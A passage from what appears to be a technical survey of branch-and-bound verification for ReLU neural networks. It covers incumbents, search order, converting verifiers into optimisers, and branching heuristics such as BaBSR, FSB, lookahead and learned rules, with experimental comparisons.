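The relaxed optimum is an incumbent only if the hidden values in the solution obey every ReLU. In the worked network, a search that recorded the root's relaxed optimum of −2.5 as the incumbent's value would close the root immediately and report a minimum that no input attains. If the search were checking whether f > 0, it would report a false counterexample.

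Sampling random inputs also takes very little compute, but it works less well for networks with more inputs. In the worked network, f is within 0.5 of its minimum for x between 2.5 and 3.25, which is about 9% of the range. If a network had five inputs and each had to fall in a slice that size, only about one random sample in 140,000 would succeed.

Gradient attacks use the slope of the network's output. Strong and colleagues use three of them:

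- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, in the direction the gradient indicates, all the way to the edge of the region.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many steps and moves back into the region whenever a step leaves it.
- L-BFGS also keeps track of how the gradient changes from step to step, and uses this to choose the next step.

On the worked network, FGSM always ends at x = 4 or x = −4, where f is 3 or 5, and misses both low points. PGD with small steps ends near x = −1 from any start below 0, and near the true minimum at x = 3 from any start above 0.

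Fischetti and Jo suggest using such a method to find a first solution, then passing it to an integer-programming solver. Solvers already have heuristics, such as local branching and proximity search, that look for a better solution close to a known one.

### What a good incumbent can save

Let m be the true minimum. Since the incumbent is a real input, its value U can never be below m. What happens to a node depends on where its lower bound lies:

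| Node's lower bound | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below m | The search has to split the node, whatever the incumbent |
| At least m, but below U | The search may split the node, but a better incumbent would close it |
| At least U | The node closes |

Work can be saved only in the middle row, which is empty for the worked network. Suppose the search started with the answer, x = 3. The root's bound of −2.5 would be below 1, so the search would still have to split the root and solve three programs. The version that splits on h₁ first, without updating the intermediate bounds, would still have to solve all seven programs.

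In Strong and colleagues' small maximisation example, the branch with an upper bound of 7 belongs in the middle row. If the search had reached this branch before finding the output of 9, it would have had to split the branch further.

The table assumes that a node's lower bound does not depend on the incumbent. Some methods benefit from making the bound depend on it. Clipping, described in the previous section, removes inputs whose output provably cannot beat the current threshold, which is U in a minimisation. At the root of the worked network, the linear lower bound −5 − 2.5x rules out every x up to −2.8 when U is 2, and every x up to −2.4 when U is 1. A better incumbent leaves a smaller region, which can have a higher lower bound.

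Yes-or-no properties are a special case because the threshold starts at 0. If the property is true, every actual output is above 0, so no candidate can lower the threshold and incumbents do not shorten the search. If the property is false, a single counterexample ends the search. For the false property f > 1.5, evaluating f at x = 3 first would refute the property without solving any linear programs.

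### Best-first and depth-first search

Best-first search always picks the open node with the smallest lower bound. Until the search finishes, that bound cannot be above the minimum, m, because either the minimum still lies in some open node, or the incumbent already equals m and every open node has a lower bound below m. The search therefore never splits a node whose bound is above m. Apart from ties, it makes only unavoidable splits, however poor its incumbent.

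Depth-first search goes to a child of the node it has just split, and backtracks when a branch closes. It can waste time on nodes whose bounds lie between the true minimum and the incumbent's value (the middle row of the table). Suppose the true minimum is 2, the incumbent's value is 5, and two nodes are open, with bounds of 0 and 3. Depth-first search may enter the node with bound 3 and explore everything below it. Best-first search would start with the node with bound 0, find the input with an output of 2, and then discard the other node without splitting it.

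Depth-first search needs little memory because it keeps at most one unexplored sibling for each level of the current path, whereas best-first search may have to store a large part of the tree. Depth-first search also quickly reaches nodes where most units are fixed, and the relaxed solution at these nodes is more likely to be feasible for the original problem. Each linear program differs only slightly from the one before it, so a solver can start from the previous solution.

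If the incumbent is optimal from the start, every order splits the same nodes (again apart from ties). Good candidates therefore help depth-first search most. In best-first search, they mainly save memory and let the search stop sooner when some optimality gap is acceptable.

If a yes-or-no property is true, the order of search should make no difference, because the search must eventually split every node with a bound of 0 or below. This assumes that the bound and the choice of split depend only on the node, which is not quite right for verifiers that learn constraints during the search.

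The algorithm of Bunel and colleagues stores each open problem together with its lower bound, which is all that best-first search needs.

### Looking for counterexamples first

Two verifiers from 2025, by overlapping teams, choose the order so as to refute false properties quickly. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, describe ABONN, and Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, describe Oliva. Both give each unresolved node the same score:

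λ · depth/N + (1 − λ) · b/b_min

Here N is the number of ReLU units, b is the node's lower bound, which is negative, and b_min is presumably the most negative bound in the tree. A node scores highly if its bound is far below zero. Depth also raises the score, because a deep node has fewer relaxed units, so a negative bound there is more likely to reflect a real violation. By default λ is 0.5.

The verifiers differ in how they use the score:

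- ABONN uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It walks down from the root, choosing at each step the child with the higher total of score and bonus. The bonus is larger for branches that it has explored less.
- The greedy version of Oliva always follows the child with the higher score. Each parent takes the higher score of its two children, so the walk ends at the highest-scoring open node in the whole tree.
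- The other version of Oliva borrows from simulated annealing. It sometimes picks a child at random, often at first and then less and less, as a "temperature" falls by 1% at each step.

The greedy version explores subproblems in nearly the order of their lower bounds, as ordinary best-first search does. In a network of 3,172 units, a depth of 20 adds only about 0.003 to the score, while the bound can add up to 0.5.

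Zhang and colleagues tested Oliva on 690 robustness problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The baseline is their own breadth-first search, which handles nodes in the order it creates them and uses the same bounds and splitting rule as Oliva. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Network | Problems | Breadth-first | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
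| Digits, 512 units | 100 | 96 | 87 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Digits, 1,024 units | 78 | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 | 53 |
| Colour images, base | 173 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 154 | 159 |
| Colour images, wide | 196 | 40 | 63 | 65 | 131 | 112 |
| Colour images, deep | 143 | 33 | 55 | 55 | 92 | 87 |

The greedy version had a median speed-up of 2.2 times over breadth-first search and a mean of 7.3. The largest speed-up was 81 times, but one problem took about 50 times longer. On true properties, Oliva and breadth-first search took about the same time, as expected from the argument above. The extra problems that Oliva solved must therefore mostly involve false properties.

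Breadth-first search is a weak baseline for false properties because it works through every node at one level before going deeper. One experiment varied λ, which sets how much the search order depends on depth rather than on the bound. Setting λ = 0 uses only the bound and gives best-first search, while λ = 1 uses only depth and gives a kind of depth-first search. On 25 problems for the wide network, the average speed-up over breadth-first search was between 3.4 and 4.7 times for values of λ from 0 to 1, and was highest at λ = 0.5. Best-first or depth-first search alone would therefore have given most of the improvement.

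Neither paper includes a gradient attack among its baselines, so it is also unclear how many of these counterexamples such an attack would have found in a second or so. The selection of problems removed the easiest cases, because it kept only those that breadth-first search could not settle at the root. NeuralSAT also ran a random attack before its search.

ABONN's results are similar. Fukuda and colleagues report that it solved 397 of 552 problems, compared with 230 for breadth-first search and 249 for α,β-CROWN. All of the gain came from colour images. On the two networks for digit images, ABONN solved 149 problems, slightly fewer than the 154 solved by breadth-first search.

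On the deep network, ABONN was also faster at proving true properties. The ABONN paper attributes this to an interaction between the search order and the rule for choosing splits. But in the algorithm as printed, that rule depends only on the splits already made on the way to the node. If the rule works that way, the search order could not change the tree, and the speed-up must have some other cause.

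Randomness is useful in practice. Zhang and colleagues compared the annealing version with ABONN on 34 false properties. On many of the harder ones, ABONN ran out of time while at least one of several annealing runs succeeded. In one case, ABONN found nothing even after running past the time limit. However, several runs take several times as much computation as one.

### Skipping levels of the tree

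*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, which can also help with true properties. It uses the fact that the lower bound usually rises along a path from the root. The search only needs the node where the bound passes zero, but an ordinary search computes a bound for every node on the way there. The paper's verifier, BMiner, fixes several units at once and skips most of those nodes.

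The simpler version makes 1 further split, then 2, then 4, then 8 and so on, until it reaches a node that closes. It then runs a binary search between the last node that stayed open and the first that closed. The second version extrapolates from the bounds. For example, if the bound is −2.1 at the root and −1.4 after four splits, it is rising by 0.175 per split and should reach zero after 12 splits, so BMiner tries depth 12 next.

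After closing a deep node, BMiner must still account for the rest of the tree. Any input outside the node must take the opposite branch at some split on the node's path. For each split on that path, BMiner therefore adds an open node with the same earlier choices and the opposite choice at that split. Together these nodes cover all the remaining inputs.

Unlike bounds from the triangle relaxation, bounds with tuned slopes can fall after a split, so Ren and colleagues checked how often this happens in α,β-CROWN. For four of their networks, the bound never fell on 97% to 99% of the paths. For the fifth, it never fell on 72%. A fall can misdirect the search, but it cannot cause a wrong proof, because BMiner closes a node only if that node's own bound is positive.

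By skipping nodes, BMiner can avoid at most about half the bound computations if the leaves stay the same, because a binary tree with L leaves has L − 1 other nodes and a proof still needs a bound for every leaf. The measured times are consistent with this limit. On the five networks, the extrapolating version took between 17% and 29% less time than α,β-CROWN on average, and 45% less in the best case. In the worst case it took 17% longer, because its estimated depth was too great and it had to backtrack. The simpler version saved only about 4%.

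The savings come from long paths. In one problem, the extrapolating version needed an average of 6.3 bounds for paths of 16 to 40 splits, while the simpler version needed 11.2. But for paths of up to seven splits, the extrapolating version needed an average of 7.1, so an ordinary search would have done just as well.

Ren and colleagues also ran Oliva on their 500 problems, again with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Adding up their five networks gives these totals:

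| Verifier | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 | 328 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 | 371 |
| BMiner, simpler version | 366 | 8 | 374 |
| BMiner, extrapolating | 373 | 12 | 385 |

Oliva was far ahead of α,β-CROWN in its own evaluation but is behind here, probably because most of the problems solved here involve true properties, for which better bounds can help but the order of search cannot. Oliva still found six times as many counterexamples. When it isn't known in advance whether a property is true, a verifier could reasonably run both kinds of search in parallel.

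### Turning a verifier into an optimiser

Most verifiers return only yes or no. Bisection can find a minimum or maximum with any of them, but Strong and colleagues argue that modifying the verifier is usually better, and they show how to do this for four classes of verifier. They frame everything as maximisation.

Exact reachability verifiers, such as ExactReach and NNV, push the whole input region through the network layer by layer to compute the exact set of possible outputs as a union of polyhedra. To check a property with several linear conditions, they solve a linear program for each condition on each polyhedron. To maximise a linear function, they solve only one program per polyhedron and take the largest result, so optimising can take fewer programs than verifying. However, there may be exponentially many polyhedra, and the method doesn't give the input that attains the maximum unless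 the verifier records which part of the input region each polyhedron came from. Those records also let it find the smallest change to an input that produces a given kind of output.

NSVerify and MIPVerify encode the network exactly as an integer program with on/off variables, and check whether any solution violates the property. The program's objective is the constant 0 when the question is yes or no. Replacing that constant with the network's output turns the verifier into an optimiser.

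MIPVerify, from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), uses the encoding with l, u and δ described earlier. It first computes intermediate bounds with interval arithmetic and then, as *No Soundness in the Real World* explains, refines them with linear programs so that as many units as possible need no on/off variable. Bisection uses yes-or-no questions to find an optimum, but MIPVerify does the reverse. According to *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, it answers even yes-or-no questions by computing the largest disturbance that the network can tolerate and comparing this with the disturbance allowed.

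**Search with reachability, and search with optimisation.** Verifiers in both of these classes divide the problem into parts and check each one. ReluVal and Neurify estimate the reachable outputs of a part, while Reluplex solves a relaxed linear program. The same change works for both. The original check returns "violated", "holds" or "unknown". Its replacement also takes the best value found so far, and returns one of the following:

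- "worse than the optimum", if the relaxed bound for this part cannot beat the best value so far
- "optimal", with a value and an input, if a real input attains the relaxed bound
- "unknown", in which case the search splits the part further

### MarabouOpt against bisection and MIPVerify

Strong and colleagues built the last of these conversions, MarabouOpt, by extending Marabou, a verifier based on Reluplex. Reluplex solves a linear program with no objective at each node. MarabouOpt adds an objective, so that the program returns an upper bound on the output, but keeps Reluplex's loose relaxation of undecided units.

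As printed, the algorithm does less to improve the incumbent than that of Bunel and colleagues. It updates the incumbent only when a real input attains the relaxed bound exactly. Otherwise it marks the node "unknown" and discards the real output, even if that output beats the incumbent. On the worked network it would discard the output of 2 found at the root. This does no harm there, but in a larger tree it could leave open many nodes that a better incumbent would close. The description also doesn't include a gradient attack to supply the first incumbent.

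The experiments covered 785 problems from three applications. Each solver had one processor, 8 GB of memory and two hours per problem.

- **Aircraft collision avoidance:** the 45 networks of 300 ReLU units and five inputs from the Reluplex experiments. There were 180 problems about the output, which asked for the largest difference between two of the network's scores, and 225 about the input, which asked for the smallest change to a single input that would produce a particular mistake.
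- **Taxiing:** three networks, with 32, 64 and 128 ReLU units, that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from an image of 16 by 8 pixels. The 180 problems asked for the largest sideways distance from the centre line that the network could report.
- **Digits:** four networks with between 100 and 800 ReLU units. The 200 problems asked for the smallest change to an image, up to 0.05 per pixel, that would make the network choose a particular wrong digit.

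MarabouBin, the bisection baseline, calls the unmodified Marabou repeatedly until the remaining range is below 0.0001. This takes up to nine calls for the digit problems. Each entry gives the number of problems solved and the total time spent on them.

| Problems | MIPVerify | MarabouBin | MarabouOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, input (200) | 61 in 99,127 s | 29 in 53,301 s | 14 in 13,209 s |
| Aircraft, input (225) | 138 in 300,558 s | 123 in 504,615 s | 174 in 226,431 s |
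| Taxiing, output (180) | 180 in 3,150 s | 120 in 20,237 s | 126 in 6,144 s |
| Aircraft, output (180) | 90 in 1,169 s | 82 in 107,422 s | 97 in 61,864 s |

MarabouOpt beat bisection on three of the four sets. On the taxiing networks it solved slightly more problems in less than a third of the time. On digits, bisection solved twice as many problems as MarabouOpt. This surprised Strong and colleagues, who left it for further investigation.

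Their description of MarabouBin suggests a possible reason. In the input problems, each call to the verifier covers only changes up to a certain size, and the first call starts in the middle of the range. If it finds a mistake there, bisection can skip the larger changes. A smaller region also leaves fewer units undecided, so each call may be much easier than MarabouOpt's single search over the full region. With 784 inputs that can all vary at once, the easier calls could easily outweigh the repeated work.

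Neither MarabouOpt nor MIPVerify was better overall. MIPVerify solved every taxiing problem and did best on digits, while MarabouOpt solved more of both kinds of aircraft problem. In the last row, MIPVerify solved 90 problems in an average of 13 seconds each, but solved none of the others within two hours. MarabouOpt solved seven more, but took about 640 seconds on average. Of the 522 problems that at least one solver finished, 86 were solved only by MIPVerify, 36 only by MarabouOpt and three only by bisection. Running MIPVerify and MarabouOpt side by side would therefore have solved 519.

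The exact answers can differ a lot within a single network. The smallest digit network misclassified one image after a change of 0.001 per pixel, while another image required a change of at least 0.048.

These results date from 2020. All three solvers ran without parallel processing, and the comparison does not include verifiers that compute bounds by propagation on a GPU. The conversion would work for those verifiers too, because it needs only a bound for each node and a real input to compare it with.

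### How close gradient attacks come

Strong and colleagues ran three gradient attacks, FGSM, PGD and L-BFGS, on the output problems and plotted each result against the true maximum. L-BFGS came closest overall. The attacks often got near the true maximum, but some fell well short, especially on problems where the true maximum was high. Those cases matter most if a high output means a large error. The comparison covers only problems that an exact solver could finish, so it doesn't show how the attacks do on harder ones.

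The attacks were fast, with median times of 0.13 seconds for FGSM, 0.19 for PGD and 0.35 for L-BFGS, although an implementation problem made a few L-BFGS runs take far longer, up to 5,893 seconds. Strong and colleagues conclude that an attack may often be close enough when nobody needs a guarantee. Even when somebody does, it is worth spending a fraction of a second to find a good first incumbent for a search that may take two hours.

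Dutta, Jha and colleagues, in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, combine local search with integer programming in a tool called Sherlock. It starts from a random input and improves it by local search until it can get no further. An integer-programming solver then checks whether any allowed input does better. If so, local search continues from the input that the solver returns. Otherwise, the current value is the optimum. In practice, the check should require a small minimum improvement so that the process cannot go on forever making tiny gains.

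On the worked network, local search from x = −3 stops at x = −1, where f is 2. The solver might then return x = 2.5, where f is 1.5, and local search from there reaches x = 3, where f is 1. On the second question the solver finds nothing lower, so the minimum is 1. This takes two questions, compared with nine for bisection to within 0.01, because local search goes directly to a local minimum instead of halving a range.

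Sherlock's last query is a yes-or-no problem whose answer is always "no", and a good incumbent can't make that answer any easier to prove. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), an earlier paper on the same tool, lists a faster replacement for the integer program as one of the main improvements still to make.

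## Choosing what to split

Three units are undecided at the root of the worked network, so the search can start by splitting any of them. The table gives the lower bound of each child after the intermediate bounds are refreshed.

| Split on | Bound if inactive | Bound if active | Worse child |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| h₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | −1.86 | 1 | −1.86 |

Splitting on h₂ gives the exact minimum. Splitting on h₁ proves f > 0 but only narrows the minimum to between 0.4 and 1. Splitting on h₃ barely improves on the root's bound of −2.5, because the error is in h₂, whose range only shrinks from [−4, 4] to [−4, 3]. The inactive child then needs another split, so even proving f > 0 takes five linear programs instead of three.

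### Trying every split

Strong branching, a rule from integer programming, amounts to computing a table like this at every node and making the split with the best result. Bunel and colleagues compare splits by their worse child, since a proof has to close both, and mention the better child or the product of the two bounds as alternatives. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, average the two improvements instead. If the parent's bound is L, which is negative, and the children's bounds are L₁ and L₂, their measure is

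(min(L₁, 0) + min(L₂, 0) − 2L) / (−2L).

The score is 0 if neither child's bound improves on the parent's and 1 if both children's bounds reach zero. A bound above zero does not raise the score further, because the child is already closed. For the property f > 0, h₁ and h₂ both score 1 and h₃ scores 0.63.

Strong branching usually produces small trees, but each decision takes far too long on a large network. The smallest colour-image network that Lu and Kumar use has 3,172 ReLU units, and their search with linear programs takes about a second per branch. If most units are undecided, testing them all to choose a single split would take most of an hour. With a faster rule, the same search finishes the easier properties in about nine minutes on average.

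### Splitting inputs or units

The search can also divide the range of an input. In the worked network, cutting the range of x in half at 0 happens to give the same children as splitting on h₂. A cut at x = 1 would leave h₂ undecided on one side and give bounds of 0.2 and 1.

Bunel and colleagues tested two ways to choose which input to split. The simpler one halves the input with the longest range. The other computes a quick lower bound for both halves of every input, then picks the input whose worse half has the highest bound. This is strong branching over inputs, with the quick bound in place of a linear program. On 20 of the aircraft properties, the second method needed about a tenth as many nodes as the first.

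Input splits work well when there are few inputs. Reducing an input's range can tighten the bounds of units in every layer, even with interval arithmetic, and neither child is ever empty. The aircraft networks have only five inputs, and the method that tries every input performed best on them.

An image has too many inputs for input splitting to work. Suppose a unit's input is the sum of 784 pixels with equal weights and ranges. Halving one pixel's range narrows the unit's range by only one part in 1,568. Halving the unit's range this way would require splitting every pixel, and a tree that does so on every path has 2^784 leaves. Splitting on the unit itself removes its relaxation error in one step. Trying every input also takes longer as the number of inputs grows. On the digit networks, input splitting solved only some of the properties that an integer-programming solver could settle within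 100 seconds.

Input splitting can do poorly even on networks with few inputs. On the networks made of two identical halves, which have 5 to 25 inputs, both input-splitting methods did worse than any method that splits on units. Input splitting also lacks unit splitting's guarantee that a path ends once there are no units left to split. The relaxation error shrinks with the input region but may never reach zero, so the search may need a tolerance to finish.

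Some properties need another kind of split. Global robustness, for example, requires that any two similar inputs give similar outputs, so a verifier has to analyse two copies of the network. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split on whether a unit's input is larger in one copy or in the other. On 817 problems, this method solved more and took less time than splitting on units in a single copy. However, knowing which input is larger does not make the difference between the unit's two outputs linear, so the method is incomplete.

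### The BaBSR score

For splits on units, Bunel and colleagues replace the trial splits with an estimate, which they call BaBSR. It is based on a quick lower bound by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter that works like the backward propagation described earlier, but with fixed slopes. For an undecided unit, the line above the ReLU is s(z − l) and the line below it is sz, where s = u/(u − l).

Suppose that propagation reaches a unit whose output has coefficient c, and whose input is z = w·h′ + b. Fixing the unit changes two constants in the bound:

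- **The bias.** An undecided unit contributes csb. An inactive unit contributes nothing, so the bound changes by −csb. An active unit contributes cb, so the bound changes by (1 − s)cb.
- **The constant in the upper line.** If c is negative, this constant lowers the bound by |c|·u|l|/(u − l), and either state of the unit removes the loss. The lower line, which applies when c is positive, has no constant.

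Writing g for the recovered loss, the score is

|min(−csb, (1 − s)cb) + g|,

and the search splits on the unit with the highest score. The minimum picks out the worse child. A single backward pass gives c for every unit, so scoring them all takes about as long as computing one bound.

For the worked network, the calculation is:

| Unit | c | b | s | Bias change, inactive | Bias change, active | Recovered loss g | Score |
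|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3 | 1 | 5/8 | −1.875 | 1.125 | 0 | 1.875 |
| h₂ | −3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| h₃ | 3 | −3 | 1/8 | 1.125 | −7.875 | 0 | 7.875 |

BaBSR therefore picks h₃, the worst choice. It estimates that splitting h₃ will lower the active child's bound by 7.875, and the absolute value turns this predicted loss into the highest score. Without the absolute value, the order would be h₂, h₁, h₃, the same as for strong branching. One toy network is no evidence of how the two versions compare on trained networks.

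The predicted fall is wrong, because the score leaves out most of what a split changes. Fixing a unit also changes the coefficients that propagation passes back to earlier layers and to the inputs. With the Wong and Kolter slopes, the bound rises slightly, from −5.25 at the root to −5 in the child with h₃ active. In that child x is at least 3, so the steeper slope in x, which the score omits, makes up for the lost constant.

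This omission also makes the score depend on where the input's zero point lies. If the worked network took x + 4 as its input, with the biases adjusted to match, it would compute the same function, but the scores would become 3.375 for h₁, 0 for h₂ and 18.375 for h₃, so the best choice would rank last.

Bunel and colleagues justify the shortcut on the grounds that, in their experience, the two constants usually account for most of the improvement, provided that weights and biases are of similar size across layers. The score also assumes that a split leaves the ranges of other units unchanged. This is a poor assumption when units in the same layer are strongly correlated, which is why BaBSR did badly on the networks with two identical halves.

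Bunel and colleagues also found that splits in a sparse convolutional layer, where each unit depends on only a few inputs, often improve the overall bound very little. BaBSR therefore ignores such a layer until all the other scores are small. At that point the researchers consider the scores unreliable and suggest choosing the split at random, favouring the other layers.

### The best split for one hidden layer

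The recovered loss g has a theoretical justification of its own. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer. They maximise the output, but the results carry over to minimisation with the signs reversed. If the relaxed program and the real network have their optimum at the same input, the relaxed bound is too low by at most the sum of

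|c|·u|l|/(u − l)

over the units with negative c. Splitting on a unit removes its term from the sum, so the split that most reduces this worst-case error is on the unit with the largest term. The rule is BaBSR without the bias.

In the worked network, only h₂ has a negative coefficient, so the rule gives the right choice even though its assumption fails. The relaxed optimum is at x = −1 and the real one is at x = 3. Anderson, Ma and colleagues expect the two optima to be close in practice, because an input that is bad for the real network is probably also bad for the relaxed one.

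Minimising the worst-case error does not necessarily minimise the actual error. For networks of any depth, it is NP-hard to choose a given number of first-layer units so that splitting on all of them gives the tightest bound. The proof reduces from the problem of choosing K sets from a larger collection so that their union is as small as possible.

Testing each unit takes two linear programs, so strong branching finds the best single split in polynomial time. This choice has been described as NP-hard, but the proof given does not show that. The difficulty is in choosing several units together, and a sequence of splits that are each the best available need not give the smallest tree.

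### Testing a shortlist

Alessandro De Palma and colleagues introduced filtered smart branching (FSB) in 2021. It combines a quick-to-compute score with a limited form of strong branching. FSB shortlists candidates with BaBSR, computes bounds for both children of each, and picks the best candidate. In the worked network, a shortlist of two would contain h₃ and h₂, and comparing their children's bounds would correct BaBSR's mistake. FSB is the standard branching rule in α,β-CROWN.

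Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, extend the test to further splits. For each candidate on the shortlist, their method does the following:

1. It splits on the candidate and computes bounds for both children.
2. It splits each child again, on a unit chosen by a cheaper rule, and computes bounds for the results.
3. It scores the results, combines the scores and restores the verifier's original state.

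FSB is the special case that looks only one split ahead. Looking further ahead takes longer, so Davis and colleagues do it only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice affects the most nodes, and use an ordinary branching rule below that.

They tested this in two verifiers. In Marabou, a split scores ab/(a + b + 1), where a and b are the numbers of other units it fixes in its two children. Fixing five in each child scores 2.3, while fixing nine in one and one in the other scores 0.8. The shortlist contains the ten units whose ranges are most evenly balanced around zero.

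The tests can also tighten the intermediate bounds at the parent. If a unit's input is positive in both children of a trial split, the verifier can fix that unit at the parent without extra computation. Davis and colleagues use this technique only in Marabou.

The table shows how many problems Marabou solved with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Pseudo-impact, Marabou's own rule, favours the units estimated to have the largest effect on how far the current solution violates the ReLU constraints.

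| Test set | Problems | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patterns | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| Computer systems | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| Digits, four networks | 2,000 | 1,082 | 1,101 | 1,073 | 1,083 |

The rise from 30 to 47 solved is the largest gain, but it is sensitive to how many levels of the tree lookahead covers. The 47 came from covering the top five levels. With four, six or eight levels the number solved fell to 36, and with ten it was 45. (The ablation table calls this setting the depth, but it appears to be the number of levels.) Because the pattern is so erratic, part of the gain may be luck.

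In α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, the gains were smaller but more consistent. Lookahead ran for the first five rounds of the search, on a shortlist of 15 units from BaBSR. On six sets of image problems that required a search, the number of properties proved rose from 411 to 413 and the average time fell by between 8% and 22%. Most of the saving seems to come from the first split. On one digit network, the average time was 14.8 seconds with FSB alone, 11.9 with one round of lookahead and 11.5 with five.

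Easy problems can take longer with lookahead. One activation-pattern problem went from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, almost all of it spent on lookahead tests. On a hard problem from the computer-systems set, seven seconds of lookahead cut the total time from 538 seconds to 66.

### Relaxation error at a single input

BaBSR scores a unit on its whole range, but the bound may fail because of an error at one input. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) gives an example of two units with equal influence on the output. One ranges from −2 to 18 and the other from −4 to 4. Where the relaxed output is lowest, the wide unit's input is 8 and the narrow unit's is 0. The upper line is then 1 above the ReLU for the wide unit and 2 above it for the narrow one, so splitting on the narrow unit removes the larger error.

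Their score, the directional relaxation gap, is |c| times this vertical distance. It is zero for units with positive c, where propagation uses the lower line. α,β-CROWN can already reduce the error for those units by tuning the lower line's slope, but only tighter bounds or a split can improve the upper line.

At the relaxed optimum of the worked network, x = −1, the line for h₂ is at 1.5 and the real output is 0. So h₂ scores 4.5, the other two units score 0, and the rule makes the best choice. But Li and colleagues use the corner of the input region where the final linear bound is lowest, which takes almost no computation, rather than solving a linear program to find the relaxed optimum. In the worked network, the corners are x = −4 and x = 4, where the line for h₂ meets the ReLU, so every score would be zero. This matters less with many inputs, because a corner rarely puts every unit at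 one end of its range.

The table compares the average number of branches and average time in α,β-CROWN. The first three networks classify colour images, and the last classifies digits.

| Network | BaBSR | Directional gap | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 1,699 branches, 9.8 s | 8, 7.1 s | 6, 10.3 s |
| Wide | 33,533, 25.2 s | 52,884, 30.9 s | 19,768, 19.6 s |
| Base | 63,474, 40.7 s | 48,757, 29.4 s | 34,936, 26.1 s |
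| Digits | 911, 8.5 s | 996, 9.6 s | 651, 8.4 s |

FSB needed the fewest branches on every network and the least time on all but the deep one. The new score succeeded most clearly on the deep network, where it was almost as accurate as FSB without testing any splits. On the wide network, it needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of the problems, but a few very large trees made its average worse. The median number of branches was 52 or less for every rule and network, so a few hard problems largely determine these averages.

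When Li and colleagues added the lower line's error to the score, the average number of branches on the base network rose from 578 to 43,855 on problems that both versions solved. Replacing c with the slope of the real network raised the average on the deep network from 8 branches to more than 300,000, probably in part because the real slope is zero for any unit that is inactive at the chosen input.

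### Imitating strong branching

A verifier could also learn to predict which splits strong branching would choose. Lu and Kumar do this with a graph neural network, which processes data arranged as nodes and connections. The graph has a node for each input, hidden unit and output of the network being verified, and that network's weights are the connections. Each hidden node starts with its unit's bounds, bias and values from the current linear program. The model passes information forwards and backwards through the layers, then scores every possible split.

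Training requires examples of strong branching, which are slow to produce. Lu and Kumar saved time by testing only the units with high BaBSR scores and a random selection covering at least 5% of each layer at each node. They ran complete searches with strong branching on a quarter of the properties that BaBSR could solve in time. For the others, they split up to ten times with a fast rule and then recorded one strong branching decision, repeating this to collect about 20 examples per property.

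After the model chooses a poor split, it tends to choose poorly again on the resulting subproblems, because they are similar to their parent. The search therefore measures the improvement after each split and switches to a fast, hand-designed rule when the improvement is too small. In the online version, the model also learns from these corrections during the search.

The three rules in the table use the same linear programs for bounding. The entries are average branches and average time.

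| Test set | BaBSR | Graph network | Graph network, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 579 branches, 545 s | 286, 273 s | 253, 209 s |
| Base, medium | 1,405, 1,370 s | 583, 592 s | 502, 556 s |
| Base, hard | 2,494, 3,128 s | 995, 1,577 s | 814, 1,369 s |
| Wide | 843, 4,137 s | 387, 2,368 s | 354, 2,179 s |
| Deep | 417, 4,016 s | 209, 2,309 s | 199, 2,220 s |

The learned rule at least halved the number of branches. On the hard set, it cut the share of unfinished problems from 41% to 22%, or to 18% with online learning. However, Lu and Kumar used BaBSR to find properties of suitable difficulty, and sorted them into easy, medium and hard by how long BaBSR took. This tends to select problems on which BaBSR happened to be slow, so the gain might be smaller on problems chosen another way.

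### Reinforcement learning

A program trained by imitation can at best match the rule it copies. In reinforcement learning, the program instead tries out decisions and learns from their results. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) applies this to Marabou. Its program receives each unit's bounds and its scores under several existing rules, along with the node's depth and the number of undecided units. It then chooses which unit to split and which of the unit's two states to explore first.

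Once a subtree closes, the program receives a penalty equal to the number of splits in it divided by the largest possible number, which is 2^k − 1 for k undecided units. This makes penalties comparable at different depths, but those near the top of the tree can be tiny. With 100 undecided units, a subtree of a million splits gets a penalty of less than 10^−23, which is almost indistinguishable from zero for the program. This may be partly why training from scratch brought no improvement. Swisa and Katz instead first trained the program on decisions made by existing rules, then let it explore. Training took about two hours.

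Tests of the method used the aircraft networks, with a one-hour limit per problem. For all rules, pseudo-impact chose the first three levels of splits.

| Rule | Safety properties solved (170) | Average time | Robustness problems solved (2,970) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147 | 693 s | 2,848 | 328 s |
| Balanced range | 143 | 771 s | 2,826 | 349 s |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 s | 2,794 | 377 s |
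| Pseudo-impact | 107 | 1,347 s | 2,407 | 750 s |

The learned rule did only slightly better than the strongest hand-made ones. The paper's abstract also reports substantially fewer solver iterations. This is true compared with pseudo-impact, but on the safety properties the learned rule averaged 839,000 iterations, more than balanced range (795,000) and BaBSR (779,000).

### Unfamiliar networks

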